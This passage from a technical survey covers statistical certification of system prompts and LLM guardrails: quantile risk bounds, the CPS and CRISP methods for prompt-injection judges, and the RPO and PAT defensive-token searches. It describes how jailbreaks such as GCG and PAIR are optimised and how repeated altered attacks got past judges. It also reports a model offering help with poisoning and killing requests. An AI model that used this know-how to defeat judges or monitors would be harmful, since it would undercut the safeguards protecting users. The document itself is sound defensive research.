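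A developer can also choose one prompt on half of the data and certify only that prompt on the other half. Under Hoeffding's inequality with $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is then exactly the same as for 20 prompts tested on all the data. Splitting gives a smaller margin for longer lists and a larger one for shorter lists. But if the chosen prompt doesn't pass, the developer has no certified prompt to deploy.

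### Bounding the tail

A bound on the mean is little help with VaR and CVaR, which depend on the upper tail of the losses. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) bound every quantile of the loss at once and calculate measures such as VaR and CVaR from those bounds. Prompt Risk Control uses their method.

Let $F(t)$ be the share of all possible responses that have a loss of at most $t$. Sort the observed losses from smallest to largest, $X_{(1)} \le \dots \le X_{(n)}$. Nobody knows $F(X_{(i)})$, the share of the whole population at or below the $i$-th observed loss. But if losses are continuous, it behaves like the $i$-th smallest of $n$ random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the losses (ties only make the bound more cautious). A statistician can therefore calculate numbers $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ in advance such that

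$$\Pr\big(F(X_{(i)}) \ge b_i \ \text{ for every } i\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

If at least a share $b_i$ of responses have a loss of $X_{(i)}$ or less, then the VaR at level $b_i$ is at most $X_{(i)}$. Together these facts give a staircase $B(t)$ that lies on or above the true VaR at every level $t$. The bound on the VaR is the height of the staircase at $\beta$, and the bound on the CVaR is its average height beyond $\beta$:

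$$\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_\beta = B(\beta), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 B(t)\,dt.$$

A developer can bound several measures, or change the measure afterwards, without another correction, because all the measures come from one staircase. For $N$ prompts, each staircase uses $\delta/N$ instead of $\delta$.

The difficulty is at the top end, beyond $b_n$, where there are no observations and the staircase has to rise to the maximum loss of 1. How much this matters depends on the choice of $b_i$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method subtracts the same margin everywhere, $b_i = i/n - c$. With 3,500 queries and 20 prompts, $c$ is about 0.029. Even if every observed response had a loss of zero, this method would have to allow for 2.9% of responses having a loss of 1, and its bound on the CVaR of the worst 5% would be $0.029/0.05$, or about 0.59. A calculation designed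 for that special case would allow for only 0.17%, giving a bound of 0.034.

The Berk–Jones method does much better than Kolmogorov–Smirnov here because it uses a smaller margin at the extremes, where $F(X_{(i)})$ varies less. Snell and colleagues improved it for CVaR by ignoring the lower quantiles, which don't affect the tail. They used the three methods to choose thresholds for recognising objects in photographs. The guaranteed CVaR was 0.971 with Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 0.453 with Berk–Jones and 0.419 with the improved version. The CVaR on test data was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all three, so even the best guarantee was about twice the observed value. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also argues that bounding the whole distribution in this way often overestimates the risk. A developer using these bounds would therefore probably reject useful prompts.

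### The chatbot experiment

Zollo and colleagues tested their method on Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2022, with user queries from a public dataset for training helpful and harmless chatbots. They had 20 candidate system prompts and 3,500 calibration queries. The Detoxify classifier scored the toxicity of each response, and a separate reward model scored its helpfulness. They used the Berk–Jones bound and required 95% confidence that a prompt met the VaR limit from the last section (at least 92.5% of responses with a toxicity of no more than 0.05).

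The prompt with the highest average reward, which told the chatbot to "provide accurate information, share wisdom, and be friendly", exceeded the limit on held-out queries. The method instead selected the prompt with the highest reward among those that qualified. This prompt was about "spreading positivity, sharing knowledge, and being kind", and it stayed within the limit. In response to one request for help killing the passengers of a roller coaster, the model suggested a way to do it under the first prompt and refused under the second.

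The experiment shows that selecting a prompt by average reward can yield one that breaks a safety limit, even when the candidates differ by only a few words. It is less informative about how safe a prompt can make a model, because all the candidates describe a friendly, supportive assistant and none specifies which requests to refuse.

It is also unclear how Zollo and colleagues corrected for the number of prompts in the experiment. They define the guarantee for all the prompts together, and for several losses they call for a Bonferroni correction that counts each pair of prompt and loss as one test. An appendix also includes a union bound, the argument behind that correction. But for the chatbot they report only $\delta = 0.05$, without saying whether they divided it by 20. If they didn't, and all 20 prompts were just over the limit with independent results, the chance of certifying at least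 one would be as high as 64%. The true figure would be lower, because prompts this similar tend to succeed and fail together when tested on the same queries.

The appendix lists 50 system prompts. Dividing by 20 is correct only if the choice of those 20 prompts didn't depend on the calibration results.

The correction would have made little practical difference. A limit on VaR is a limit on how often toxicity exceeds a threshold, here 0.05. A test of that single quantile would certify one prompt if no more than about 6.7% of its 3,500 responses exceeded 0.05. With the correction for 20 prompts, the cut-off would be about 6.3%. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certify system prompts for a model that screens incoming requests, and state explicitly that they divide the error probability by the number of prompts in a fixed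 pool.

More importantly, the limit doesn't cover the worst 7.5% of responses, which could all have a toxicity of 1. At a million responses a day, that would be 75,000. Zollo and colleagues could have used the same staircase to calculate a limit on the CVaR, which would cover these responses but be looser.

### When the queries change

These bounds apply to queries like the ones in the calibration set. Zollo and colleagues also extend the method to cases where a developer expects a different mix of queries, by resampling the calibration set to match that mix.

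Suppose 10% of calibration queries are medical, but half of the queries in deployment will be. The *importance weight* of a query $x$ is how much more common it will be in deployment:

$$w(x) = \frac{d_T(x)}{d_S(x)},$$

where $d_S$ and $d_T$ are the probability densities of queries in the calibration and deployment populations. In the example, a medical query has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and any other query a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. *Rejection sampling* then keeps each calibration query with probability $w(x)/b$, where $b$ is the largest weight, here 5. Out of 1,000 queries, it keeps all 100 medical ones and about 100 of the other 900. The new sample has the right mix, but it is only a fifth of the size. In general about $n/b$ queries remain, so a large shift is expensive.

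In practice nobody knows the weights. The developer collects unscored queries from the deployment population and trains a classifier to distinguish them from calibration queries. Under a smoothness assumption on the two densities, the classifier's output gives an interval for each weight, and with probability at least $1-\delta_w$ all the intervals contain their true weights. The method uses the midpoints for rejection sampling and builds the quantile bound from the resampled losses. If the widest interval has width $\epsilon < 1$, the method then lowers the bound on $F$ by $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ at every point, which makes the quantile bound more cautious to allow for errors in the weights. The final bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta_w$.

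That final adjustment makes the method poorly suited to rare harms. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, it has to allow for an extra 5.3% of responses with the maximum loss. This is more than the worst 5% that the CVaR averages over, so the bound would be 1.

Zollo and colleagues tested the extension on a more forgiving measure, the median. They had 40,000 scored queries from the ordinary dataset and 38,961 unscored ones from a *red-team* dataset, in which people had deliberately tried to elicit harmful responses. The test used one system prompt, chosen in advance, and set both $\delta$ and $\delta_w$ to 0.05, so the bound held with 90% confidence. The results for median toxicity on the red-team queries were:

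| Naive bound, ignoring the shift | Bound adjusted for the shift | Observed on test queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00078 | 0.01541 | 0.00083 |

The naive bound was slightly too low. The adjusted bound held but was about 19 times the observed value. Zollo and colleagues point out that it would still satisfy a limit of 0.025, so it has some use. But half of the responses to these queries could be arbitrarily toxic without affecting the median, and a developer worried about attacks cares most about that half.

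The method also assumes that only the inputs shift, so a given query has the same distribution of losses in both populations. With a fixed model, a fixed prompt and an automated scorer, this is mostly true by construction, provided the query includes everything the model reads. The assumption could fail if users have long conversations with the deployed model but the calibration set contains only opening messages.

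New attacks are a bigger problem, because reweighting can't add a type of query that the calibration set lacks, and the developer needs a sample of the attacks to estimate the weights. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that a truly adversarial population wouldn't be adversarial if it were easy to anticipate. The guarantee covers only the red-team queries used in place of future attacks.

A different approach is to adjust the safeguards during deployment. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) filters a model's responses and keeps adjusting the filter's threshold to control the CVaR of toxicity. The experimenters test this by making the worst responses more severe over time. Continual adjustment suits a population that changes over time better than a one-off calibration does, but it needs reliable toxicity scores throughout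 deployment, and it controls a filter rather than the choice of prompt.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The formulas above hold for any language model and any distribution of losses. But they rely on assumptions about how the losses were obtained, and a developer can break these assumptions without noticing.

The bounds assume that the calibration queries are independent draws from the deployment population. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), which uses similar bounds to decide when a model can stop computing early, makes the same assumption. Safety tests often violate it because testers try many versions of the same request. A set of 100 harmful requests with ten jailbreaks each contains 1,000 inputs but may carry little more information than 100 independent inputs.

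*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) illustrates the size of the error. Under one of its rules for selecting answers, a model kept 1,724 answers to 373 problems, and 62 of the answers were wrong. Treating every answer as independent gave an upper bound of 4.4% on the error rate, while counting one answer per problem gave 6.6%. Across eleven such rules, the second bound was 1.5 to 2.7 times the first. A developer who counts jailbreak variants as separate queries could therefore certify a prompt that doesn't meet the limit. It is safer to draw one variant of each request at random, or to average the loss over the variants and count each request once.

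The model must also stay the same, including its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its responses are. A certificate for one version doesn't cover an updated one, so the developer has to repeat the calibration after every update. This is feasible for a short list, though in the chatbot experiment it would still mean generating and scoring 70,000 responses. A developer could avoid most of this work by testing only the prompt already in use.

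The guarantee limits only the loss measured by the harm score. If a judge misses a third of harmful responses, a certified rate of 5% could mean a true rate of 7.5%. More calibration data tightens the bound on the measured rate but doesn't correct the judge's errors. Zollo and colleagues' appendix includes an example in which a user asks Flan-T5 about poisoning a large water supply, and the model offers to help and asks what kind of poisoning the user is interested in. The reply is polite, and Detoxify scores the response without the question, so a certificate based on Detoxify is weak evidence about whether the model will help with dangerous requests.

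One response is to treat the automated score and the human score as separate quantities and control the human one. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* does this, although its experiment used no new human ratings. It used Detoxify's scores in place of human scores, and scores from a version of Detoxify retrained on biased data as the automated scores. With real people, the number of responses they could rate would limit how tight the bound could be.

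Finally, the list of prompts must be complete before anyone looks at the calibration results. Suppose no prompt qualifies, and the developer reads the failures, rewrites the most promising prompt and tests it on the same queries. The new prompt's score is partly a result of fitting it to those particular queries, and dividing $\delta$ among one more prompt doesn't correct for this. The developer would need a fresh calibration set, or a method that accounts for the repeated use of the old one.

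## Statistical guarantees when the search itself uses the test results

The guarantees in the last section require the list of prompts to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration results. Most prompt optimisers can't do this, because they write each new prompt in response to the failures of earlier ones. Queries already used to test the earlier prompts therefore no longer give a fresh test of the new one.

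Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed with a simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the resulting error can be large even when the data contain no pattern. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, and set half the records aside as a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier can beat 50% on new records.

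Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't have accounted for the error of 13 percentage points. If the analyst counted every attribute and the final classifier as separate tests, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of only about 2.5 points at 95% confidence. The correction fails because the analyst used the holdout results to build the classifier.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, draw the same distinction. Standard corrections account for the luck in picking the best candidate and the errors that build up over many tests, both of which would occur even with new data in every round. These corrections don't account for candidates that depend on earlier results from the same data.

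As expected, prompt optimisers produce larger gains on the questions used in the search than on unseen ones. Across 17 searches in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation questions that guided the revisions, but by 5.2 points on unseen questions. When Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave the optimiser the test questions as feedback, it reached 95.3% on them, compared with 73.4% without that feedback. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also reports a smaller gain on 500 held-out tasks than on the 24 tasks used to choose the prompt, and attributes the gap to selection on a small, noisy sample.

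The simplest remedy is to use new data in every round, but the amount of data needed then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Labelled attacks are expensive, so a way of reusing them would be useful.

### Certifying a prompted judge

Jawad and colleagues' work on guardrails, cited in the last section for its treatment of a fixed pool, also covers the harder case where the search itself uses the test results. A guardrail is a filter that screens text going into or out of another model. Here it is a general-purpose language model that answers BLOCK or ALLOW according to a system prompt $p$. The risk $R(p)$ is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, and the usefulness $U(p)$, or benign pass rate, is the share of harmless texts that it lets through. The goal of the search is to find the system prompt that maximises $U(p)$ while keeping $R(p)$ at or below a limit $\alpha$.

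The protected model may refuse an attack that the judge missed, so a missed attack doesn't always lead to harmful text. If an attack can succeed only after the judge allows it, a 10% limit on missed attacks also limits successful attacks to 10%, and the true rate could be much lower. But the limit doesn't cover harmful responses to messages that the dataset labels as harmless.

Each example in this setting already has a label, so the loss depends only on whether the judge blocked a known attack. This is one advantage over the toxicity experiments in the last section, where the loss depended on how a classifier rated each response.

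Developers usually adjust a filter by moving a threshold on its score. Many hosted models don't provide a usable score, so the prompt's wording is the main control. Jawad and colleagues propose two methods, CPS and CRISP, to search for that wording. They use 20% of the labelled data for training, 60% for certification (the calibration set) and 20% for the final test.

### CPS: generate a pool, then certify it

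CPS keeps the search and the certification separate:

1. It draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, on each one. This produces a pool of 20 prompts.
2. It runs every prompt on the certification set and calculates an upper bound on its missed-attack rate.
3. It keeps the prompts whose bound is at or below $\alpha$.
4. It selects the one with the highest benign pass rate on the harmless certification examples.

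The certification data are not used to write the prompts, so correcting for 20 candidates is enough. If no prompt qualifies, CPS returns nothing.

The upper bound is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. Suppose a prompt misses $k$ out of $m$ attacks, with $k<m$. The bound at error level $\beta$ is the rate $\theta$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\theta^j(1-\theta)^{m-j}=\beta.$$

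If a prompt's true miss rate equalled the bound, it would miss $k$ attacks or fewer with probability $\beta$, and this would be less likely at any higher rate. The true rate therefore exceeds the bound in at most a fraction $\beta$ of random draws of the certification set.

With no missed attacks, the bound is $1-\beta^{1/m}$. The experiments allow a total error probability of 0.10, so each of the 20 prompts gets $\beta = 0.10/20 = 0.005$. To certify a limit $\alpha$, a prompt with no misses needs

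$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.005}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

This comes to 51 attacks for a 10% limit and 528 for a 1% limit. These figures are optimistic because most useful prompts miss some attacks. Deepset, the smaller of the two prompt-injection datasets in the experiments, has 149 certification attacks, and a prompt can miss at most five of them (3.4%) and still qualify for the 10% limit. BIPIA, the larger dataset, has 903 attacks, of which a prompt can miss at most 67 (7.4%).

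CPS also comes with a guarantee about usefulness. With probability at least $1-\delta_U$, the selected prompt's true benign pass rate is within $\epsilon_U$ of the best in the certified set, where

$$\epsilon_U = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta_U)}{b}}$$

for $N$ candidates and $b$ harmless certification examples. With 20 candidates, 500 harmless examples and $\delta_U=0.05$, the slack is about 0.16. The selected prompt might let through 80% of harmless texts when another certified prompt would let through 96%. Reducing the slack to 0.05 would take about 5,350 harmless examples. The guarantee also makes no comparison with prompts outside the certified set, so it can't show that the search found a good prompt in the first place. If the risk limit is to hold at the same time, the two error probabilities add up, and 0.10 and 0.05 leave 85% confidence.

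### CRISP: use the certificates to guide the search

CPS can't repair a pool in which every prompt is too permissive. CRISP instead uses certification results to decide what to rewrite. It starts from a simple hand-written prompt and runs for 20 rounds, each with up to two rewrites.

CRISP uses a language model to rewrite two prompts. The first is the certified prompt with the highest benign pass rate on the training data. The model receives this prompt with up to three harmless examples that the prompt wrongly blocked and up to three attacks that it correctly blocked, and revises it to allow the harmless examples. The second is the uncertified prompt with the lowest missed-attack rate on the training data, which the model revises to block attacks that the prompt missed.

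The examples come only from the training data, but the choice of which prompt to rewrite depends on which prompts have a certificate, so information about the certification attacks reaches later prompts. CRISP doesn't use the harmless certification examples until the end, when it selects the certified prompt that lets through the most of them. It therefore has the same kind of usefulness guarantee as CPS, with $N$ replaced by 41, the largest possible number of prompts after 20 rounds.

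### Guess-and-Check

To limit how much the search learns from the certification attacks, CRISP uses a procedure called Guess-and-Check, which comes from Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*. CRISP's version handles each new prompt as follows:

1. *Guess.* The procedure calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound from the training attacks. If this exceeds $\alpha$, the prompt gets no certificate, and the procedure doesn't look at the certification attacks.
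2. *Check.* Otherwise, it calculates the same kind of bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is higher than the certification bound, it releases the training bound. The search learns only that the check passed.
3. *Round.* If the check fails, the procedure releases a rounded version of the missed-attack rate on the certification set, plus the margin from the training bound. It also records a failure, which makes later certificates harder to obtain. If no valid rounding exists, the search stops.

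This restores the guarantee because, once the training data and the random choices of the language model that rewrites the prompts are fixed, the next prompt depends only on the outcomes of the earlier checks. In principle, one could therefore list every prompt that the search might produce, for every possible series of outcomes, before looking at the certification attacks. The argument behind Bonferroni's correction would apply to that fixed list.

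The list would be very long. Even if each check could only pass or fail, there would be 524,288 possible histories before the twentieth check. Dividing the error probability equally among them would leave about 0.0000002 for each. Guess-and-Check divides it unequally, so that histories with few failures get more. After $i$ checks and $f$ failures, the error level for the next check is

$$\beta = \frac{\delta_R\, c_i\, c_f}{\nu}, \qquad c_j = \frac{6}{\pi^2(j+1)^2}, \qquad \nu = \binom{i}{f}\prod_{\ell=1}^{f}\Big(\Big\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma_\ell}\Big\rfloor+1\Big).$$

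Here $\delta_R$ is the total error probability, and $\gamma_\ell$ is the spacing of the grid used for rounding at failure $\ell$. The binomial coefficient counts the possible positions of the failures, and the product counts the rounded values the procedure could have released. The weights $c_j$ sum to 1, so the error levels for all possible histories add up to at most $\delta_R$.

With $\delta_R=0.10$ and no failures, $\beta$ falls from 0.037 at the first check to 0.00009 at the twentieth. To qualify for a 10% limit, a prompt with no misses then needs 32 training attacks at the first check and 89 at the twentieth. It needs still more certification attacks to pass the check. Deepset has only 58 training attacks, so CRISP can make at most four checks on it under a 10% limit. The first prompt to reach a check can miss at most one training attack, and later ones can't miss any.

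A single failed check can end the search, even though the budget is described as shrinking gradually. Suppose that on BIPIA, with 301 training attacks and a 20% limit, the first prompt to reach a check misses 30 training attacks, or 10%. Its training bound is about 13.6%. The check fails if the prompt misses more than about 11.5% of the certification attacks, which is only slightly more than in training. After a failure, the search ends because the margin of 3.6 percentage points is smaller than the 4.7 points needed for a valid rounding. Prompts that already have certificates keep them, but CRISP can't look for better prompts.

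Reusing the data is still much better here than splitting it. Dividing BIPIA's 903 certification attacks among 40 rewrites would leave about 22 for each, so even with no misses, the lowest possible bound after correcting for 40 tests would be about 24%. Rogers and colleagues also found that checks can fail rarely when the guesses are good. In one simulation with 30,000 records and 40,000 questions, only four checks failed, and the guaranteed error was almost always less than twice the actual error.

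Other methods use the same counting argument with different feedback. *VERSE* (2026), on optimising the software around AI agents, compares how much different kinds of feedback reveal. With 100 pass-or-fail validation tasks, a yes-or-no answer about improvement has two possible values and a score has 101, but a list of the tasks that changed outcome has up to $3^{100}$. Many optimisers use this kind of detailed feedback because it helps them write better prompts, but it also gives them the most opportunity to fit the validation set.

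The method of Sun and colleagues returns only the decision to accept or reject each candidate. They tested it on a language model that revised a classification program for 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. Up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements, but this method accepted no false improvements. Its final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. The method certifies improvement over the current version, so a developer with an absolute safety limit would need a different test. The result suggests that a search can make progress with very little feedback from the protected data.

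### Results on prompt injection

Jawad and colleagues used four datasets. Two of them concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read, hoping the model follows them. In BIPIA, the instructions are hidden in otherwise ordinary documents, while Deepset contains direct attacks and jailbreaks in user messages. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini. Each cell below gives the missed-attack rate and then the benign pass rate on test data.

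| Judge | Limit | BIPIA, CPS | BIPIA, CRISP | Deepset, CPS | Deepset, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.84 | 0.02 / 0.58 | none | 0.02 / 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.86 | 0.11 / 0.86 | 0.05 / 0.97 | 0.13 / 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.88 | 0.20 / 0.86 | 0.16 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.10 | none | 0.01 / 0.78 | none | 0.04 / 0.94 |
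| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20 | none | 0.14 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.99 | 0.05 / 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.30 | 0.17 / 0.86 | 0.18 / 0.89 | 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.09 / 1.00 |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. CPS certified nothing in four of the 12 settings, while CRISP certified a prompt in all 12.

CPS's failures seem to have different causes. With GPT-5.4-mini on BIPIA, a prompt could miss 149 of the 903 certification attacks (16.5%) and still qualify for the 20% limit, so all 20 prompts in the pool must have missed more than that. CPS needed a better prompt, which CRISP found. With GPT-4o-mini on Deepset, the main problem may have been too little data. The prompt that CPS chose at the 20% limit missed only 5% of test attacks, so it may well meet a 10% limit too, but the 149 certification attacks were too few to show it.

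CPS is sometimes the better choice. At the 10% limit on BIPIA with GPT-4o-mini, CRISP's prompt let through only 58% of harmless documents, while CPS's let through 84%. Guess-and-Check's stricter requirements probably explain part of the difference. CPS allows a prompt to miss 7.4% of the certification attacks. CRISP allows it to miss only about 7% of the training attacks at the first check, and this falls to 4% by the twentieth even if no check fails. CRISP's prompt missed 2% of test attacks, far below the limit, and blocked many harmless documents as a result. At the 30% limit, it let through 86% of them.

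The certified prompts also compared well with those from ordinary optimisers, which maximised average accuracy. On BIPIA with GPT-4o-mini, the prompt from ProTeGi missed 19% of attacks and let through 80% of harmless documents. CRISP's prompt for the 20% limit did better on both measures. Some of the advantage may come from extra data, because the ordinary optimisers had only the 600 training examples, while CPS and CRISP also used 1,800 certification examples to choose their prompts.

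On Deepset, certification appears to have made the prompt somewhat less useful. ProTeGi's prompt for GPT-4o-mini missed 7% of test attacks and let through 95% of harmless messages, while CRISP's prompt, certified for the 10% limit on missed attacks, let through 83%. But ProTeGi's 7% is four misses out of 55, and a prompt with a true miss rate of 10% would miss four or fewer about 35% of the time, so this test doesn't give a developer enough evidence that ProTeGi's prompt meets the limit.

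A single split of the data can't show how often the guarantee holds, so Jawad and colleagues also reran CRISP on 50 random redraws of BIPIA, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 redraws at the 20% limit and in all 50 at the 30% limit, and every certified prompt stayed within its limit on test data. The guarantee therefore held more often than the promised 90%, but the average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half of what the limits allowed. A less cautious method might have found more useful prompts. The redraws came from the same pool of examples, so they overlap.

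The redraws also can't show whether the examples are independent, as the bound assumes. The datasets exclude exact duplicates, but the same injected instruction could still appear in several BIPIA documents. A random split would then put it in both the certification set and the test set, so the test wouldn't reveal the dependence.

Most of the benefit of CRISP's search came early. In a separate run on BIPIA with GPT-5.4-mini and a 20% limit, the starting prompt didn't qualify, but one rewrite produced a certified prompt that let through 50% of harmless test documents. After ten rounds, the selected prompt let through 83%, and another 30 rounds didn't change the selection. At the 30% limit, the longer search found a prompt that let through the same share of harmless documents as the ten-round prompt (84%) but missed fewer attacks (16% instead of 24%).

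### Screening responses

The other two datasets test a judge that reads an assistant's responses. The judge must block responses that reveal a confidential system prompt in one dataset, and responses that disclose sensitive information, such as personal or medical details, in the other. These tasks are closer to limiting harmful output directly, although both cover a narrow kind of harm. Jawad and colleagues report results for them only with GPT-5.4-mini and the 30% limit.

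All the certified prompts met the limit, but they didn't always beat those from ordinary optimisers. On system-prompt leakage, CPS and the ordinary optimiser ProTeGi both let through 78% of harmless responses, but CPS missed 21% of leaks and ProTeGi missed 15%. CRISP missed 8% of leaks and let through 60% of harmless responses. MIPROv2, another ordinary optimiser, did better on both measures, missing 6% and letting through 65%. The test contains only 52 leaks, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

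On sensitive information, MIPROv2 missed 13% of disclosures and let through 97% of harmless responses. CPS missed 15% and also let through 97%, while CRISP missed 22% and let through 96%. Only the unoptimised prompt exceeded the limit, missing 52%. Certification therefore gave a statistical guarantee for these tasks without improving the measured results. A limit of 30% missed disclosures would also be too loose for many products.

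### Repeated attempts

The certificate assumes one attempt per attack. To test repeated attempts, Jawad and colleagues made many altered versions of each of 30 attacks from the BIPIA test set and sent them to GPT-4o-mini. They counted an attack as missed if the judge allowed at least one version. The miss rate reached 80% by 40 attempts with MIPROv2's prompt and by 100 attempts with GEPA's. With CRISP's prompt for the 10% limit, it stayed at or below 7% through 100 attempts.

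That is a large difference, but CRISP's 7% is two attacks out of 30, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. The same prompt blocked 42% of harmless documents, so much of its robustness may come from blocking anything that looks unusual. The experimenters used the same altered versions against every prompt, and an attacker who studied the judge's answers might do better. But they also counted any allowed version as a successful attack without testing whether it would still work on the protected model, which could exaggerate the danger. They describe the experiment as a diagnostic and say the guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts or adaptive attackers.

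## Experiments that search for defensive tokens against simulated attacks

Two methods from early 2024 prepare for adaptive attackers by using an optimiser to search for a defensive prompt while a simulated attacker keeps searching for inputs that defeat it. Zhou and colleagues developed Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), and Mo, Wang and colleagues independently developed Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), described in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024). Researchers still compare new defences with RPO, as in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) and *Reactivating Alignment* (2026).

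Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023, including Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later models have had different safety training. The results are useful for comparing search methods, but they are weak evidence of how well the same strings would protect a current model.

### Choosing tokens with gradients

Neither method scores whole responses during the search. The developer instead fixes a reply that the model should give to a harmful request, such as "I am sorry, I cannot fulfill this request", and calculates how probable the model finds it. Let $\tilde{x}$ be a harmful request after a jailbreak, $s$ the defensive string and $y_{\text{ref}}$ the refusal. The defender's loss is

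$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\tilde{x}, s) = -\log P(y_{\text{ref}} \mid \tilde{x}, s).$$

A refusal with a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Unlike the harm scores in earlier sections, this loss depends on the probability of one specific text, which makes it a cruder measure of safety. But it changes smoothly with the numbers in the model's input, so the optimiser can calculate a gradient.

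RPO searches for a suffix of 20 tokens. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 640,000 ways to change a single token, and testing them all at every step would be far too slow. The gradient gives a cheap estimate of what each change would do. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token now at position $i$ and $e_v$ is the embedding of a possible replacement, then

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} \approx (e_v - e_i) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}.$$

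Zhou and colleagues use this estimate as follows:

1. They calculate the gradient at each position in the suffix, added up over 25 harmful requests.
2. At each position, they shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest predicted fall in the loss. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. They draw 64 of these at random and calculate the actual loss for each.
4. They make the swap with the lowest loss and begin the next step.

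The third step is necessary because the estimate is accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a whole token isn't tiny. After 500 steps, the search has tested 32,000 suffixes, a very small fraction of the possible suffixes.

The search takes a few hours on one graphics processor. Zhou and colleagues estimate that it needs about an eighth of the computation used to optimise an attack string, and they think this is because models already tend to refuse. The difference may instead come from the number of candidates tested, since their attack searches ran for the same number of steps but tested 512 candidates in each, eight times as many as the defensive search.

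A developer needs the model's weights to calculate gradients, which rules out a direct search on GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran the whole search on Llama-2-7B and pasted the finished suffix into the other models' inputs.

### How RPO chooses its attacks

Searching for refusals to unmodified requests would achieve little, since most models refuse those anyway. RPO's objective therefore contains a second optimisation problem, in which the attacker tries to make a harmful reply $y_{\text{harm}}$ as probable as possible:

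$$\min_{s} \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\tilde{x}^{*}, s), \qquad \tilde{x}^{*} = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{x}, s),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\log P(y_{\text{harm}} \mid \tilde{x}, s)$ and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of jailbroken versions of request $x$. The attacker's choice $\tilde{x}^{*}$ depends on the suffix, so it can change whenever the suffix changes.

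In the experiments, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains three kinds of attack. GCG adds an optimised string of tokens to the request, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly based on the replies, and the third is a popular hand-written jailbreak. Every 50 steps, Zhou and colleagues generate a new GCG attack and a new PAIR attack for each request with the current suffix in place, and leave the hand-written jailbreak unchanged. They use whichever of the three makes the harmful reply most probable as the input for the next 50 steps.

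This selection happens only ten times in a full run, because generating new attacks takes a lot of computation. Between selections, the suffix is optimised against attacks made for an earlier version of it. An attack that the suffix already resists may therefore stay in use for dozens of steps, while another that has become more dangerous goes undetected until the next selection.

### How PAT weighs refusals against answers

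PAT searches for a 15-token prefix in much the same way as RPO, but it updates the attack much more often. Each of its 100 rounds first improves a simulated 20-token attack string while the prefix stays fixed, then improves the prefix while the attack string stays fixed. PAT uses only one attack string, which is shared by 25 harmful requests and resembles a GCG attack, so its search covers a narrower set of attacks than RPO's.

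The more important difference is that PAT's objective includes harmless requests. RPO optimises its suffix on harmful requests alone, so nothing in its objective counts against a suffix that causes refusals everywhere. PAT's prefix minimises

$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}(s) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\tilde{x}, s),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$ is the negative log-probability of a good answer to a harmless question. (Here $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1, not a risk limit.) At $\alpha = 0$, only refusals of harmful requests matter. At $\alpha = 1$, only answers to harmless ones do, and the attack has no influence on the prefix. The harmless questions come from a pool of 100 that people had typed into the search engine Bing.

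The benign loss has a smaller role in the printed algorithm than the formula implies. The optimiser shortlists replacement tokens using the gradient of the refusal loss alone, and uses the benign loss only to compare the candidates it has drawn. A token that would help with harmless questions but do little for refusals would probably never reach the shortlist.

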